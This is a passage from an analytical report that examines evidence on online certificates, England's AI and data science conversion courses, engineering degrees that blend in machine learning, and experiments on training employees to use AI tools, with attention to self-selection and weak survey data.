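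Levy Yeyati and colleagues use these patterns to distinguish skill from signalling. If credentials mainly build skill, each one relevant to the job should raise pay and irrelevant ones should not. If they mainly signal general qualities such as diligence, the first should raise pay whatever its subject and later ones should add little. *Certifications*, which an outside body awards after testing the person, fit the skill explanation. *Certificates* and badges fit the signalling explanation, because holders earned more with their first one, relevant or not, while additional ones brought no further gain and sometimes a loss.

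Most Coursera credentials are certificates, so someone who already has one is likely to gain little from earning more. The evidence about causes is less conclusive. Certified workers might earn more with each certification because their employers require one for each step up the pay scale, even if the workers learn nothing new. The researchers treat their interpretation as tentative.

The study judges relevance against a person's current job, which makes its results hard to apply to people who want to change occupation. Suppose a claims clerk earns a certification in network support. While she still processes claims, it counts as irrelevant and brings her little extra pay. Once she moves into network support, it counts as relevant and her higher pay contributes to the premium. The averages therefore combine people whose credential helped them move with people who were already in the occupation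 when they earned one. They do not show how likely a clerk who earns the certification is to get the new job.

### How much self-selection may add

Workers decide which credentials to earn and which to list. They may leave out those that did not help them, which would make credentials as a whole look more valuable than they are. Levy Yeyati and colleagues respond that selective listing cannot explain why collecting irrelevant credentials brings no gain, because people chose to list those too. This is a fair defence of that finding, but not of the 3.8 percent premium. It also does not explain why irrelevant credentials sometimes go with lower pay. People who are struggling to find work may take one course after another, in which case the low pay would not be a result of the credentials.

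Ambitious people are more likely to get credentials, and they would probably earn more than others even without them. Some employers also pay for a certification for someone they have already decided to promote. In the Swiss voucher study, the pay advantage of people who took courses shrank by more than three-quarters once the researchers accounted for schooling, earlier pay and other characteristics. The résumé study already adjusts for many such differences, so its estimates may shrink less. But premiums of 3.8 and 1.8 percent are small enough that a slight remaining bias could explain them, especially the lower one.

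In *Beyond Traditional Academic Degrees*, Baird, Bozick and Zaber (2021) tried to get around self-selection. Using national survey data from 2015 and 2016, they predicted whether people held a credential from how common credentials were among others of the same background in the same local labour market. Someone whose peers often hold credentials is more likely to get one, whatever their own ambition. The estimated gains in employment were large and mostly among women, and the effect on pay was bigger for people without a bachelor's degree, which supports the résumé study's finding that such workers benefit most. The estimates are reliable only if places where credentials are common among a group do not also offer that group better jobs for other reasons. Adjusting for the average wages of each person's peers, as the study did, helps but may not be enough.

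An average premium can also hide many credentials that don't raise wages significantly. The Burning Glass Institute examined more than 23,000 credentials using 65 million career histories, comparing the holders of each with similar workers. Only 12 percent of the credentials led to significant wage gains, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Holding New Credentials Accountable for Outcomes* (2025). The top tenth raised wages by nearly $5,000 a year, though some of that gain probably reflects differences between workers that the matching didn't remove. The 12 percent is also a share of credentials rather than of holders. A single popular certification may have more holders than hundreds of obscure ones, so a typical worker's chance of a significant gain could be higher or lower than 12 percent.

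### How employers read online credentials

Employers express enthusiasm for micro-credentials in surveys run by course providers. *New Data on Micro-credentials* (eCampus News, 2025) describes a Coursera survey of more than 2,000 students and employers in six regions, in which 90 percent of employers said they would offer higher starting salaries to candidates with micro-credentials, often 10 to 15 percent more. *Microcredentials Give Grads Edge in Tough Job Market* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the vast majority of employers in a newer Coursera survey were also inclined to do so.

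The résumé study found a premium less than half that size, even for relevant credentials and without fully correcting for self-selection. Employers can say in a survey that they would pay more without having to do so. The same survey found that 87 percent of employers had hired someone with such a credential in the past year, but many of those people may have got the job for other reasons.

Job advertisements provide better evidence. Burning Glass Institute and OneTen's *Credential Fluency* (2026) covers more than 1,000 large US employers and finds that companies hiring for the same kinds of jobs differ sharply in how they treat credentials. Some, including LinkedIn and the software company Procore, regularly request credentials and hire people who have them. These companies tend to name specific credentials. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, requires a certification in inbound marketing,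 and the IT services firm Infosys gives priority to credentials in designing systems on Amazon's cloud. Many other companies say they value credentials but do not act on it.

Part of the reason may be that there are too many certificates to keep track of. *Credentials appendix* (2026), from the US education policy group All4Ed, counts 1.5 million non-degree credentials, most with no data on outcomes. It concludes that employers struggle to make sense of them and often do not consider them when hiring. A certificate can only work as a signal if whoever reads the application knows what it took to earn it.

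Earlier experiments, which tested different credentials, found employers sceptical of online education. For a study published in 2016, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly varied qualifications. They applied for entry-level business and health jobs in five large US labour markets, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. A credential from a for-profit college brought no advantage for jobs that did not require a degree. When a job did require one, J-PAL reports, applicants with for-profit credentials were over 20 percent less likely to hear back. Athey and Palikot cite this study and a later one as evidence that online degrees help applicants less than traditional ones.

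Those results date from a time when many employers associated online study with expensive for-profit colleges, and the pandemic has since made online study ordinary. They also concern college credentials, from short certificates to bachelor's degrees, whereas a certificate from a course platform usually adds to the education a person already has. In a 2020 experiment that Athey and Palikot also review, Rivas, Baker and Evans showed hypothetical profiles to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Profiles with an online course credential did better than profiles without one. This is weak evidence, because the people choosing were not real employers and had nothing to lose from a bad hire.

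### People who start but do not finish

The Coursera experiment covered only learners who had finished a course, and the premium in the résumé study applied only to people with a credential to list. Someone deciding whether to enrol also has to consider the chance of dropping out. Coursera relied on that chance being high when it told learners in its prompt that only a certain percentage manage to complete the course.

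Inside Higher Ed describes an older survey of people who had completed Coursera Specializations or MicroMasters, another kind of online course series. Nearly two-thirds had paid the fees themselves, and 13 percent had an employer cover the cost. The survey's report suggests that completion rates were low because most learners did not think the benefits outweighed the costs. Because the survey covered only people who finished, this explanation is a guess about those who did not. Some of them may have been satisfied with learning the one thing they wanted.

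Low completion makes a certificate more informative to employers, because it sets the holder apart, but it also lowers the expected return from enrolling. For example, a 3.8 percent premium on a $50,000 salary is worth $1,900 a year to a certificate holder. If only one learner in ten earned the certificate, the gain would average $190 a year for each person who enrols.

### Certificates in AI

In Coursera's survey, 96 percent of students wanted degree programmes to include credentials in generative AI, according to eCampus News (2025). The survey measured what students want, so it is not evidence that the certificates affect hiring. McKinsey reports more encouraging evidence, an elevenfold growth in employers' demand for "AI fluency". But an employer can want people who use AI well without accepting a certificate as proof that they do.

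The measured outcomes mostly concern subjects other than AI. The Coursera experiment included people who had taken "Neural Networks and Deep Learning", but its averages cover 7,355 courses. The last participants earned their certificates in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers had much idea what to ask of applicants who claimed AI skills.

The résumé study's method is also poorly suited to general AI certificates, because it counts a credential as relevant to an occupation when an unusually large share of the people who hold it work in that occupation. A certificate in machine-learning engineering would count as relevant for software engineers. Holders of a certificate in everyday use of AI, which accountants, nurses and marketers might all earn, would not be concentrated in any one occupation, so the study would tend to classify the certificate as irrelevant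 even if it were useful in all of them.

Another problem with studies based on online profiles is that people rewrite their profiles. Research by Stanford University and Revelio Labs, published in July 2026, found that 19.7 percent of established US LinkedIn users had edited the title or description of a job they had already left, according to HRD's *Why NZ employers can no longer trust an old LinkedIn job title*. Using 2026 profiles to study the workers of 2022 would overstate how common AI skills were by about 30 percent, according to The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories*. If people add AI skills to an old job after getting a better one, the skills will appear to have come first and led to the new job. Course platforms can avoid this error because they record when they issued each certificate.

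A certificate from an AI company would resemble the product certifications that HubSpot and Infosys look for, which are useful to employers that use the product but much less useful to those that use a competitor's. All4Ed warns that narrow technical credentials become obsolete as the labour market changes, and AI products change faster than most. A course on how to phrase requests to one year's model may be of little use with the next year's.

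AI also weakens online certificates in every other subject. Coursera learners typically earn them by completing coursework and passing assessments, and an unsupervised learner can now ask an AI model to do much of both. Employers who suspect this will give less weight to any certificate without a supervised exam. The Coursera experiment measured how recruiters responded in 2022 and 2023, when finishing an online course was still fairly good evidence that a person had done the work.

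## Courses that combine machine learning with engineering or another field

A degree takes longer than an online certificate and usually includes supervised projects, so it could give employers better evidence of what a graduate can do. Universities combine machine learning with other subjects in two main ways. A *conversion course* is a master's course that trains graduates of other subjects in a new field, so a biologist may become a data analyst. A blended engineering course teaches machine learning to people who will go on working as engineers. England has funded conversion courses on a large scale, but their evaluators know much more about who enrolled than about what happened to them afterwards. Studies of blended courses are far smaller and mostly report grades, confidence or expert opinion.

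### How England's conversion courses work

In 2019 the UK government decided to fund conversion courses in AI and data science because it expected a shortage of specialists. Retraining graduates was likely to be quicker than training new undergraduates. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, divided £13.5 million between course development (£3.5 million) and 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, with priority for women, Black students and disabled students.

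Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated this first phase for the Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), a British charity. Twenty-eight institutions offered 37 courses, more than 30 of them new. Most full-time courses lasted a year and ended with a project and dissertation. Many started with a bootcamp in programming or mathematics, and graduates mentioned studying statistics, machine learning, databases and ethics. Keele University taught newcomers to the subject separately for the first six weeks, and the University of Exeter recruited doctoral students to mentor its newcomers.

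A year is a short time to learn a new field. One student described a six-week module, with one or two lectures a week, that was meant to cover the whole of the programming language Python and the database query language SQL. Students who already knew computing complained that the first half of the year repeated what they knew. Others said that the teaching was too theoretical or left out software that employers use. Growing classes made individual help harder to provide. The University of Hull's course went from 31 students in its first year to more than 600 in its third.

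These are individual complaints, and 81 percent of the graduates who answered a survey were satisfied overall. Mellors-Bourne estimates that at least 85 percent of students finish, although some take longer than planned.

### Whether the programme met its target

The government wanted the programme to add 2,500 highly skilled workers to the UK's AI and data science workforce by autumn 2023. The Office for Students' *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* reports that the programme exceeded this target, but the figure it cites, 7,600 enrolments by September 2023, counts students rather than workers. Mellors-Bourne acknowledges that the evaluation could not count how many people had entered AI work, so it measured progress towards 2,500 graduates instead. The programme easily met this less demanding target, with at least 6,000 graduates expected eventually.

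Most of the students came from abroad. UK residents fell from 56 percent of the intake in the first year to 14 percent in the third, and accounted for 2,129 enrolments in total. If 85 percent of them finished, about 1,800 UK residents graduated. Even if all of them went into AI or data science, the programme would also have needed about 700 international graduates to work in those fields in the UK.

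Many graduates probably found related jobs in the UK. In the survey of recent graduates, 45 percent had a new job or an offer. Among those in work, 88 percent had jobs related to the course and 95 percent worked in the UK. At these rates, about 2,250 of 6,000 graduates would have had related UK jobs within a few months of finishing, and others would have found work later. The programme may therefore have come close to its workforce target or exceeded it, but the evidence does not show that it exceeded the target by much.

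Some of these people would have studied AI anyway. The number of people starting master's courses in AI and data science across the UK doubled from 3,905 in 2019/20 to 7,885 a year later, and the funded courses accounted for only about 35 percent of the increase. In Mellors-Bourne's student survey, 38 percent of respondents had applied to at least one other conversion course in a similar subject.

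Like the Swiss vouchers, the scholarships involved some deadweight loss. Half of the UK scholarship holders who answered the survey said that they would not have enrolled without the money. Each scholarship was worth £10,000, so at face value the government spent £20,000 for each additional UK student. Only a third of all scholarship holders said the same, which implies £30,000 per additional student. The true cost could be lower because some respondents were unsure, but it could also be higher because recipients may exaggerate how much they needed the money.

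### What the scholarships changed

The second phase, from 2023 to 2025, limited scholarships to UK residents. Its third interim evaluation, CRAC's *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), reports at least 8,710 enrolments on 70 courses and 1,578 scholarships, close to the target of 1,635. Unlike the first phase, the second also has a comparison group of students on similar master's courses outside the programme. The table shows who started in 2023–24.

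| | Scholarship holders | Other students on funded courses | Students on comparison courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Declared a disability | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (UK residents only) | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| Aged over 25 | 55% | 50% | 35% |

The funded courses were more diverse almost entirely because of the scholarship holders. Government money for scholarships ended with the 2024–25 academic year, and universities told CRAC that they would offer very few of their own. Much of the gain in diversity may therefore disappear.

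The courses attracted people from other subjects, with or without a scholarship. Among UK students on the funded courses, 71 percent had a first degree outside computing, mathematics, engineering and closely related sciences, compared with 37 percent on the comparison courses. This somewhat overstates how big a change of subject the students made, because CRAC groups economics with the arts, and many economists already know a good deal of statistics.

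### What graduates did next

Both phases relied on surveys to find out what graduates did after the course, and few people replied. In the first phase, about 14 percent of students answered a survey early in the course, and about 10 percent of those eligible answered one at the end. A follow-up about a year after graduation received 37 complete replies out of up to 900 possible. In the second phase, CRAC had 239 usable replies by November 2025, from no more than about 7 percent of the full-time students who started in 2023–24.

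| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 265 | 239 |
| New job or job offer | 45% | 29% |
| Started a doctorate | 8% | 12% |
| Stayed in earlier job | 8% | 13% |
| Still looking for a position | 36% | 46% |
| UK graduates with a new job, offer or doctorate | 73% | 53% |

With so few replies, the results depend heavily on who chose to answer. In the first phase, 53 percent of respondents had a new job, an offer or a doctorate. The true figure would be about 5 percent if none of the people who didn't reply had any of these, and about 95 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range would require other data.

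Outcomes look worse in the second phase, which would fit the weaker hiring of beginners since 2022. But the samples are small and include different mixes of students, so the difference could have other causes.

Neither evaluation shows what graduates would have done without the course, and the comparison group covers only who enrolled. A job afterwards is not necessarily a gain, because 73 percent of surveyed students in the first phase had been working in some capacity before they enrolled, and 54 percent had held a full-time job in a long-term career. The published survey results do not include pay, so they cannot show whether these people earned more afterwards.

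In 2024–25 universities received 1,974 eligible applications for 810 scholarships. Where eligible applicants outnumbered scholarships, universities could have tested the programme better by choosing recipients by lottery and comparing the later earnings of winners and losers, with an adjustment for losers who paid for the course themselves. CRAC scheduled its final report for autumn 2026 and hoped to include official data on graduates' jobs, which would reduce the problem of low response rates but would not replace a lottery.

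### How much employers contributed

Employers had complained of a shortage of AI skills, but they paid for very little of this training. Fewer than 8 percent of the UK students without a scholarship who answered the first-phase survey received any money from an employer. In the second phase, industry funded 12 scholarships, although universities had expected 26. Companies gave more in kind, through mentoring, placements and other support that universities valued at £5.49 million.

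About a third of first-phase students did an industry placement, and more wanted one. In the second phase, 53 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with their opportunities to engage with industry. Per Scholas and Year Up, by contrast, built their programmes around introductions to employers. A university that enrols hundreds of students at a time, many of them new to the country, would struggle to do the same.

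A master's degree in data science is general training, which would explain why employers wanted the skills but left students and the government to pay. Employers' failure to pay does not show that the degrees lacked value. Of the 65 second-phase respondents with a new job or offer, 42 said their qualification had been required or very important for getting it. This is modest evidence that employers took the degree into account, though it comes only from people who got a job or offer.

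### An engineering degree with machine learning, course by course

A blended undergraduate course has to teach engineering and machine learning together, unlike a conversion course, which can assume that students already have a degree. *Designing an Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Engineering* (Schleiss, Manukjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a bachelor's degree in AI engineering that five German universities run jointly. The degree lasts seven semesters, and a standard course within it takes 150 hours of work.

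| Semester | Engineering and mathematics | Computing and AI | Projects and other courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical drawing; mathematics 1; electrical engineering | Data engineering; introduction to computer science; introduction to AI engineering | |
| 2 | Mechanics 1; mathematics 2; measurement technology | Fundamentals of machine learning | Business administration; project on prototyping AI systems |
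| 3 | Mechanics 2 and 3; mathematics 3 | Industrial AI systems; deep learning; software engineering and IT project management | Project on machine-learning programming |
| 4 | Signal processing; two introductory courses in a specialisation | AI-based monitoring and control; explainable and secure AI | AI reflection and ethics |
| 5 | Three courses in the specialisation | | Two electives; project on running machine-learning systems |
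| 6 | Three courses in the specialisation | | One elective; interdisciplinary engineering project; project on building models of technical systems |
| 7 | | | Internship; bachelor's thesis |

Students specialise in agriculture, health technology, green engineering, manufacturing and logistics, or mobile systems. The specialisation courses also teach AI, applied to data from the chosen industry.

Established engineering degrees have less room for new courses. In *Giving Mechanical Engineers Intelligent Tools*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a single 39.1-hour course at the University of Arkansas. They argue that mechanical engineering students already have heavy timetables, and that computer science departments teach AI through examples, such as language processing, that have little to do with engines or cooling systems.

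The Arkansas course uses boiling instead. Boiling liquid can cool electronics or a reactor, but above a certain heat a layer of vapour covers the hot surface and the equipment can burn out. Students complete four projects:

- predicting the flow of heat from temperature readings
- training a model to recognise from photographs whether boiling has passed the danger point
- grouping the photographs without being told which are which
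- forecasting how much vapour will appear in the next frames of a video

### Predicting when a bearing will fail

Monitoring a bearing, a common industrial task, draws on several of the German courses, including measurement technology, signal processing and AI-based monitoring. A bearing lets a shaft turn smoothly, often on a ring of steel balls. If the outer track chips, each ball that passes over the chip makes a small knock, which a sensor can record as vibration.

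An engineer can calculate how often the knocks should come. For a simple bearing with a fixed outer track, the number per second is

*(number of balls ÷ 2) × shaft turns per second × (1 − ball diameter ÷ diameter of the circle through the balls' centres).*

Suppose a motor turns 30 times a second on a bearing with nine balls, each 8 mm wide, arranged in a 40 mm circle. The formula gives 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 knocks a second. If the motor slows to 25 turns a second, this falls to 90. A model trained only on data from the higher speed might associate 108 knocks a second with damage and miss the same fault at the lower speed. An engineer would know to divide by the shaft speed first, which gives 3.6 knocks per turn in both cases.

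The sensor also has to be in the right place and take readings often enough. A sensor on the bearing's solid housing will pick up the knocks clearly, but one on a thin metal cover may mostly record the cover rattling. At 200 readings a second, a vibration of 108 cycles a second produces the same readings as one of 92, so no model can distinguish them.

Knowing what is physically possible helps people question a model's reassuring output. If a bearing's vibration rises for weeks and then drops, a model may classify the bearing as healthy. An engineer knows that chipped steel does not repair itself, so they will suspect a loose sensor, a lighter load or a chip whose edges have worn smooth.

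Machine learning is useful because real recordings are much messier than the formula. Gears and neighbouring machines add vibrations, and several faults can overlap. A model can learn from many labelled recordings which combinations of measurements indicate damage, then check hundreds of machines continuously. In *Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection of Electric Motor Bearings Using Vibration Analysis*, Abdul Rahim and Abd Rahim recorded vibrations on a test rig under five operating conditions and compared five models, the best of which was 96.8 percent accurate.

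A model that is 96.8 percent accurate can still raise mostly false alarms in a factory, because most bearings there are healthy. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 bearings are damaged and that the model is equally accurate on damaged and healthy ones. It will detect nearly all 10 damaged bearings, but it will also flag about 32 healthy ones, so roughly three in four alarms will be false.

Whether that matters depends on the cost of checking. Suppose each failure costs $20,000 and a check always prevents it. If a check costs $500, the factory spends about $21,000 to avoid about $194,000 in failures. If checking means stopping a production line and costs $8,000, the factory spends about $331,000 to avoid the same failures and would be better off without the system. It could set a higher threshold for alarms or add a cheap second test, but to choose between them, someone has to know what a stoppage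 costs.

### What evaluations of the engineering courses measured

Schleiss and colleagues asked 19 people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the German curriculum's courses matched the skills it was supposed to teach. The average was 3.89. The eight teachers who had helped to design the degree gave it 4.50, while six other teachers gave it 3.17 and five industry experts 3.80. Without the designers, the average falls to about 3.5. The designers may understand the plan better, but they also have a stake in it. The ratings reflect what experts expect of the degree and provide no evidence about what its students learn or how much they earn.

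The Arkansas study does report student results, but the groups were small, with about 25 students taking the course in its first year and 14 completing it in 2023. Grades rose from a median of about 75 in 2021 to mostly the high 80s and low 90s in 2023. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to worked examples and sample code that instructors began providing after the first year. This help may have taught students more, but that can't be determined from the grades, because the help also made the projects easier to complete and different students enrolled each year.

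Several students later published papers based on their projects, for example on measuring laser-drilled holes. These papers are better evidence that the students could apply the methods, though graduate students tended to produce the stronger projects and might have published anyway.

*Implementation and Evaluation of a Predictive Maintenance Course Utilizing Machine Learning* (Niemirowski, Hall and Cruse, 2023) describes a course that taught nine students at Louisiana Tech University to predict how much longer simulated jet engines would last. The instructors evaluated the course by asking students on the first and last day how confident they were in their abilities. Confidence can matter to someone starting a new kind of work, but it can also increase without an equal increase in skill.

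Students' enthusiasm is even weaker evidence of a course's effect. Li and colleagues summarise a study by Kim, Choi and Kim (2023), *Introducing Machine Learning In Undergraduate Mechanical Engineering Mechatronics Classes*, in which students were enthusiastic about machine learning whether or not they had taken the course.

None of these results concerns jobs or pay, though Li and colleagues say they may later follow their students into work. The Arkansas course opens by comparing the salaries and career paths of mechanical engineers with and without AI expertise, to motivate students. Self-selection distorts this comparison, as it does comparisons of people with and without certificates.

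### Breadth and its costs

The main argument for mixing subjects is that people need to know a field to judge what AI produces in it. In the bearing example, an AI model can now supply the formula and write the code, but it may not have the information that someone attached the sensor to a loose cover. One industry expert whom Schleiss and colleagues interviewed wanted graduates who ask the right questions about where data came from, even if they lack a specialist's full knowledge. Another said that university exercises use data that everyone knows will work, whereas in a company the hard part is often getting usable data.

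This argument also fits the US payroll evidence that experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Laboratory work and internships can teach some of that knowledge. A conversion course has less time to teach it, but many of its students already have some from their previous field. For instance, a nurse who retrains in data science already knows why a hospital's records are incomplete. Mellors-Bourne reports students' previous industries separately from the industries they entered, so it is unclear how many combined their old knowledge with the new.

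Retraining people as AI specialists carries a further risk, because entry-level programmers work in one of the occupations most exposed to AI. An engineer who learns machine learning can still fall back on engineering.

The most common objection is that students learn too little of either subject. Nine of the 19 experts doubted that the German degree would teach some skills, such as programming, in enough depth. Eight worried about overloading students, and 11 saw a risk that the subjects would not fit together. If teachers don't connect the subjects, students must work out for themselves how measurement technology relates to machine learning. The experts suggested that teachers meet regularly and share course materials, which takes less work than redesigning every course.

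Depth matters most for building new models or certifying that a structure is safe, and specialists usually do this work better. Many employers, however, need someone who can judge whether a project is feasible, build a prototype and talk to the specialists. One of the teachers who designed the German degree described the graduate's role in roughly those terms, and did not expect a new graduate to develop a commercial product.

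It is harder to say what employers will pay for engineers who also know machine learning. McKinsey reports growing demand for "AI fluency", but employers may want engineers with degrees in machine learning or engineers who have taken a short workplace course in using AI tools. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the pay of engineers who learned machine learning in different ways but have similar grades, experience and employers.

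AI tools also change before students graduate. Experts interviewed about the German degree had already noticed that its plan, published in August 2025, left out generative AI. A student who started that autumn would finish in early 2029. Mathematics, mechanics and measurement will change much less in that time, so a university can protect students from this by teaching those subjects thoroughly and using specific AI software only in projects, which teachers can rewrite every year.

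## Teaching employees to work with AI: the workplace experiments

Most people whose jobs AI changes will stay with their employer and learn to use the tools it buys, perhaps after a short course, rather than go back to university. Claims about how well this works often conflate three questions: how access to AI changes people's work, what training in its use adds, and whether people learn skills they keep when they no longer have the tool. There is good evidence on access, very little on training, and mixed evidence on lasting skill.

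### What access to an AI assistant does

The best-known study of access to AI took place at a large US company that sells software to small businesses. In late 2020 the company began giving its customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. During text chats, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent decided what to send. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

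In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used the records of 5,172 agents to compare those who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not become measurably more productive and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after eight to ten. The assistant probably helped by passing on the best agents' methods to people who had not yet learned them.

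Managers chose who got the assistant first, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results. A bigger problem is that every agent attended a three-hour online training session before getting access, so the 15 percent is the combined effect of the session and the assistant. The researchers also had no data on individual pay. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay, so faster agents may have earned more, unless the company raised its targets.

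Access to AI can also narrow gaps between people with different levels of education. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve and let a randomly chosen group use AI. More educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. The education gap persisted in a follow-up exercise without AI. In their August 2026 version, they conclude that AI narrows differences in what people can produce with it, while differences in underlying skill remain.

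### What training adds: the Copilot experiment

To measure what training adds, researchers could give everyone the same AI tool, train a random half, and later compare the two groups' work. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this design in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. at a one-day training event. All of them could use Copilot, an AI assistant made by Microsoft, which also employs the researchers.

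The employees worked in pairs on a plan for adopting AI in their part of the company (Task A). Each then wrote a response to concerns about AI, such as privacy and job losses (Task B). The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to two groups, which received different instructions for both tasks.

| | Morning group | Afternoon group |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for Task A | Use Copilot however you like | Discuss the plan on a video call, then have Copilot draft it from the transcript |
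| Pairs who produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Training for Task B | Copilot's features and basic prompts | Treating Copilot as a "thought partner", with practice in refining its answers |
| People who produced a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Full marks, among those who produced a response | 62% | 77% |

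The compulsory procedure in Task A seems to have backfired. The afternoon pairs, who were told to follow it, would have scored lower than the morning pairs even under the most favourable assumption about missing plans. But the plans were graded by an AI model that tended to give longer plans higher scores, and the morning pairs wrote 740 words on average while the afternoon pairs wrote 454. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 to 3.3 points. Many afternoon participants also never managed to follow the procedure. Of the 165 who reported what had happened, 77 had been unable to meet their partner on a call. The low scores therefore partly reflect technical and logistical problems that better preparation might have avoided.

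The results for the "thought partner" training are harder to interpret. The difference in average scores was not statistically significant, partly because two-thirds of all responses got full marks, which left little room for improvement. Farach and colleagues then found that a larger share of the afternoon group's responses got full marks, but they chose this comparison after seeing the scores, and it leaves out everyone who submitted nothing. When those people are counted, 35 percent of the afternoon group got full marks, compared with 39 percent of the morning group. Some people had left the event, so these figures do not show that the training did harm, but they remove most of the reason to think that it helped.

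Even with complete data, the experiment could not have isolated the effect of the "thought partner" training, because everyone who received it had just been through the frustrating procedure in Task A, and nobody else had. Separating the two effects would have required four groups, including one with only the training and one with only the procedure. The time of day also differed between the groups. Because the morning group received ordinary Copilot training, the experiment compares two kinds of training and cannot show whether either is better than none.

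The afternoon group's attitudes to AI improved more between the end of Task A and the end of Task B. But the group started Task B with a lower opinion of AI, probably because Task A had gone badly. As with the rise in earnings after Ashenfelter's dip, much of the improvement may have been a recovery that would have happened without training.

### Why some people gain more from AI than others

Companies often respond to uneven results by teaching staff to write better prompts. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, provide some support for this approach, although they studied students rather than employees. They asked 179 people at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could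 use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and help from other students.

The ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent on the final exam, and the group without it averaged 48 percent. Anand and Idan call this a productivity gain of about 17 percent, but it is a difference in exam scores. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the students who took the exam may no longer have been comparable.

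Students' "AI interaction competence", the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine them, predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little prior knowledge gained more than others if they had this ability, but much less if they did not.

A course in prompting might not produce the same gains, because the researchers did not assign competence at random, and students who use AI well may also be more curious or more careful. The measure of competence is also unclear, because Anand and Idan list it among the abilities that students rated themselves on but later describe it as inferred from behaviour. They recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes for employees but did not test any.

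Some of the beginners in the ChatGPT group received a map of the main topics and a suggested order for studying them. They averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for beginners without the map, and their scores varied less. The gap in average scores is only weakly significant, but it was largest for students who were poor at using AI. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The map outlined the subject but gave no advice on prompting, which suggests that some people who seem bad at using AI mainly lack the background to know what to ask.

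### Why surveys of trained workers can mislead

Experiments on AI training are rare, so companies and consultants often rely on surveys, in which workers who have had training typically report using AI more. The most careful surveys of AI use at work come from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Where employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 83 percent of workers had used them, compared with 47 percent where employers did not. Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, found no effect of chatbots on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

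Encouragement probably explains some of the gap in use, but employers are more likely to encourage AI use, and to train people in it, where AI is already useful. Suppose a company has 100 report writers, 80 of whom would use AI with or without training, and 100 site inspectors, 20 of whom would. It trains 80 of the writers and 20 of the inspectors, chosen at random within each job, and the training has no effect.

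| | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Report writers who use AI | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Site inspectors who use AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| **All who use AI** | **68 of 100** | **32 of 100** |

A survey of this company would find that trained workers were more than twice as likely to use AI. Comparing people in the same job would correct for differences between jobs, but the result would still be misleading if the keenest people in each job had volunteered for the course. Causation can also run the other way when people who already use AI heavily ask their employer for training.

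Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Two weeks later, people in that group were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their own jobs, and after two months they were 1.6 times as likely. A single introduction to a tool can increase its use, though the effect would probably be smaller now that most office workers have already tried such a tool.

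### AI as an aid to human trainers

Employees can also benefit from AI they never use themselves. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied the call centre of a large financial company in Western Europe. Its agents met a personal trainer for 30 to 60 minutes every two weeks on average. Before AI was added to the training, the trainer prepared by listening to three of the agent's recent calls, which trainers and agents often considered unrepresentative.

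In 2023 the company introduced software that analysed transcripts of every call. The software, which did not use generative AI, labelled each call by topic, measured how long the agent talked or put the customer on hold, and flagged habits such as using filler words. Only the trainers could see the results, and they decided what to discuss with the agent. Two teams switched to the new system in May and two in July, while a fifth team continued as before until November.

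Across 147 agents and nearly 188,000 calls, the new system cut average call-handling time by about 10 percent, or by 9 percent (roughly a minute per call) in Fouarge and colleagues' preferred estimate. Agents with less than four months in the job improved by 17 percent, and longer-serving agents by 7 percent. The newer agents mostly put customers on hold less and got better at topics they had found difficult. Longer-serving agents used fewer filler words and hedges such as "maybe". Customer satisfaction rose slightly, so the agents were probably not just rushing calls.

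The gain is similar in size to the fall in chat time that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found when agents received AI suggestions. Here the agents had no AI help during calls, so they must have changed how they worked. They may have learned more, but they may also have worked faster because they knew their trainer could now see data on every call. The improvement on difficult topics suggests that learning explains at least part of the gain.

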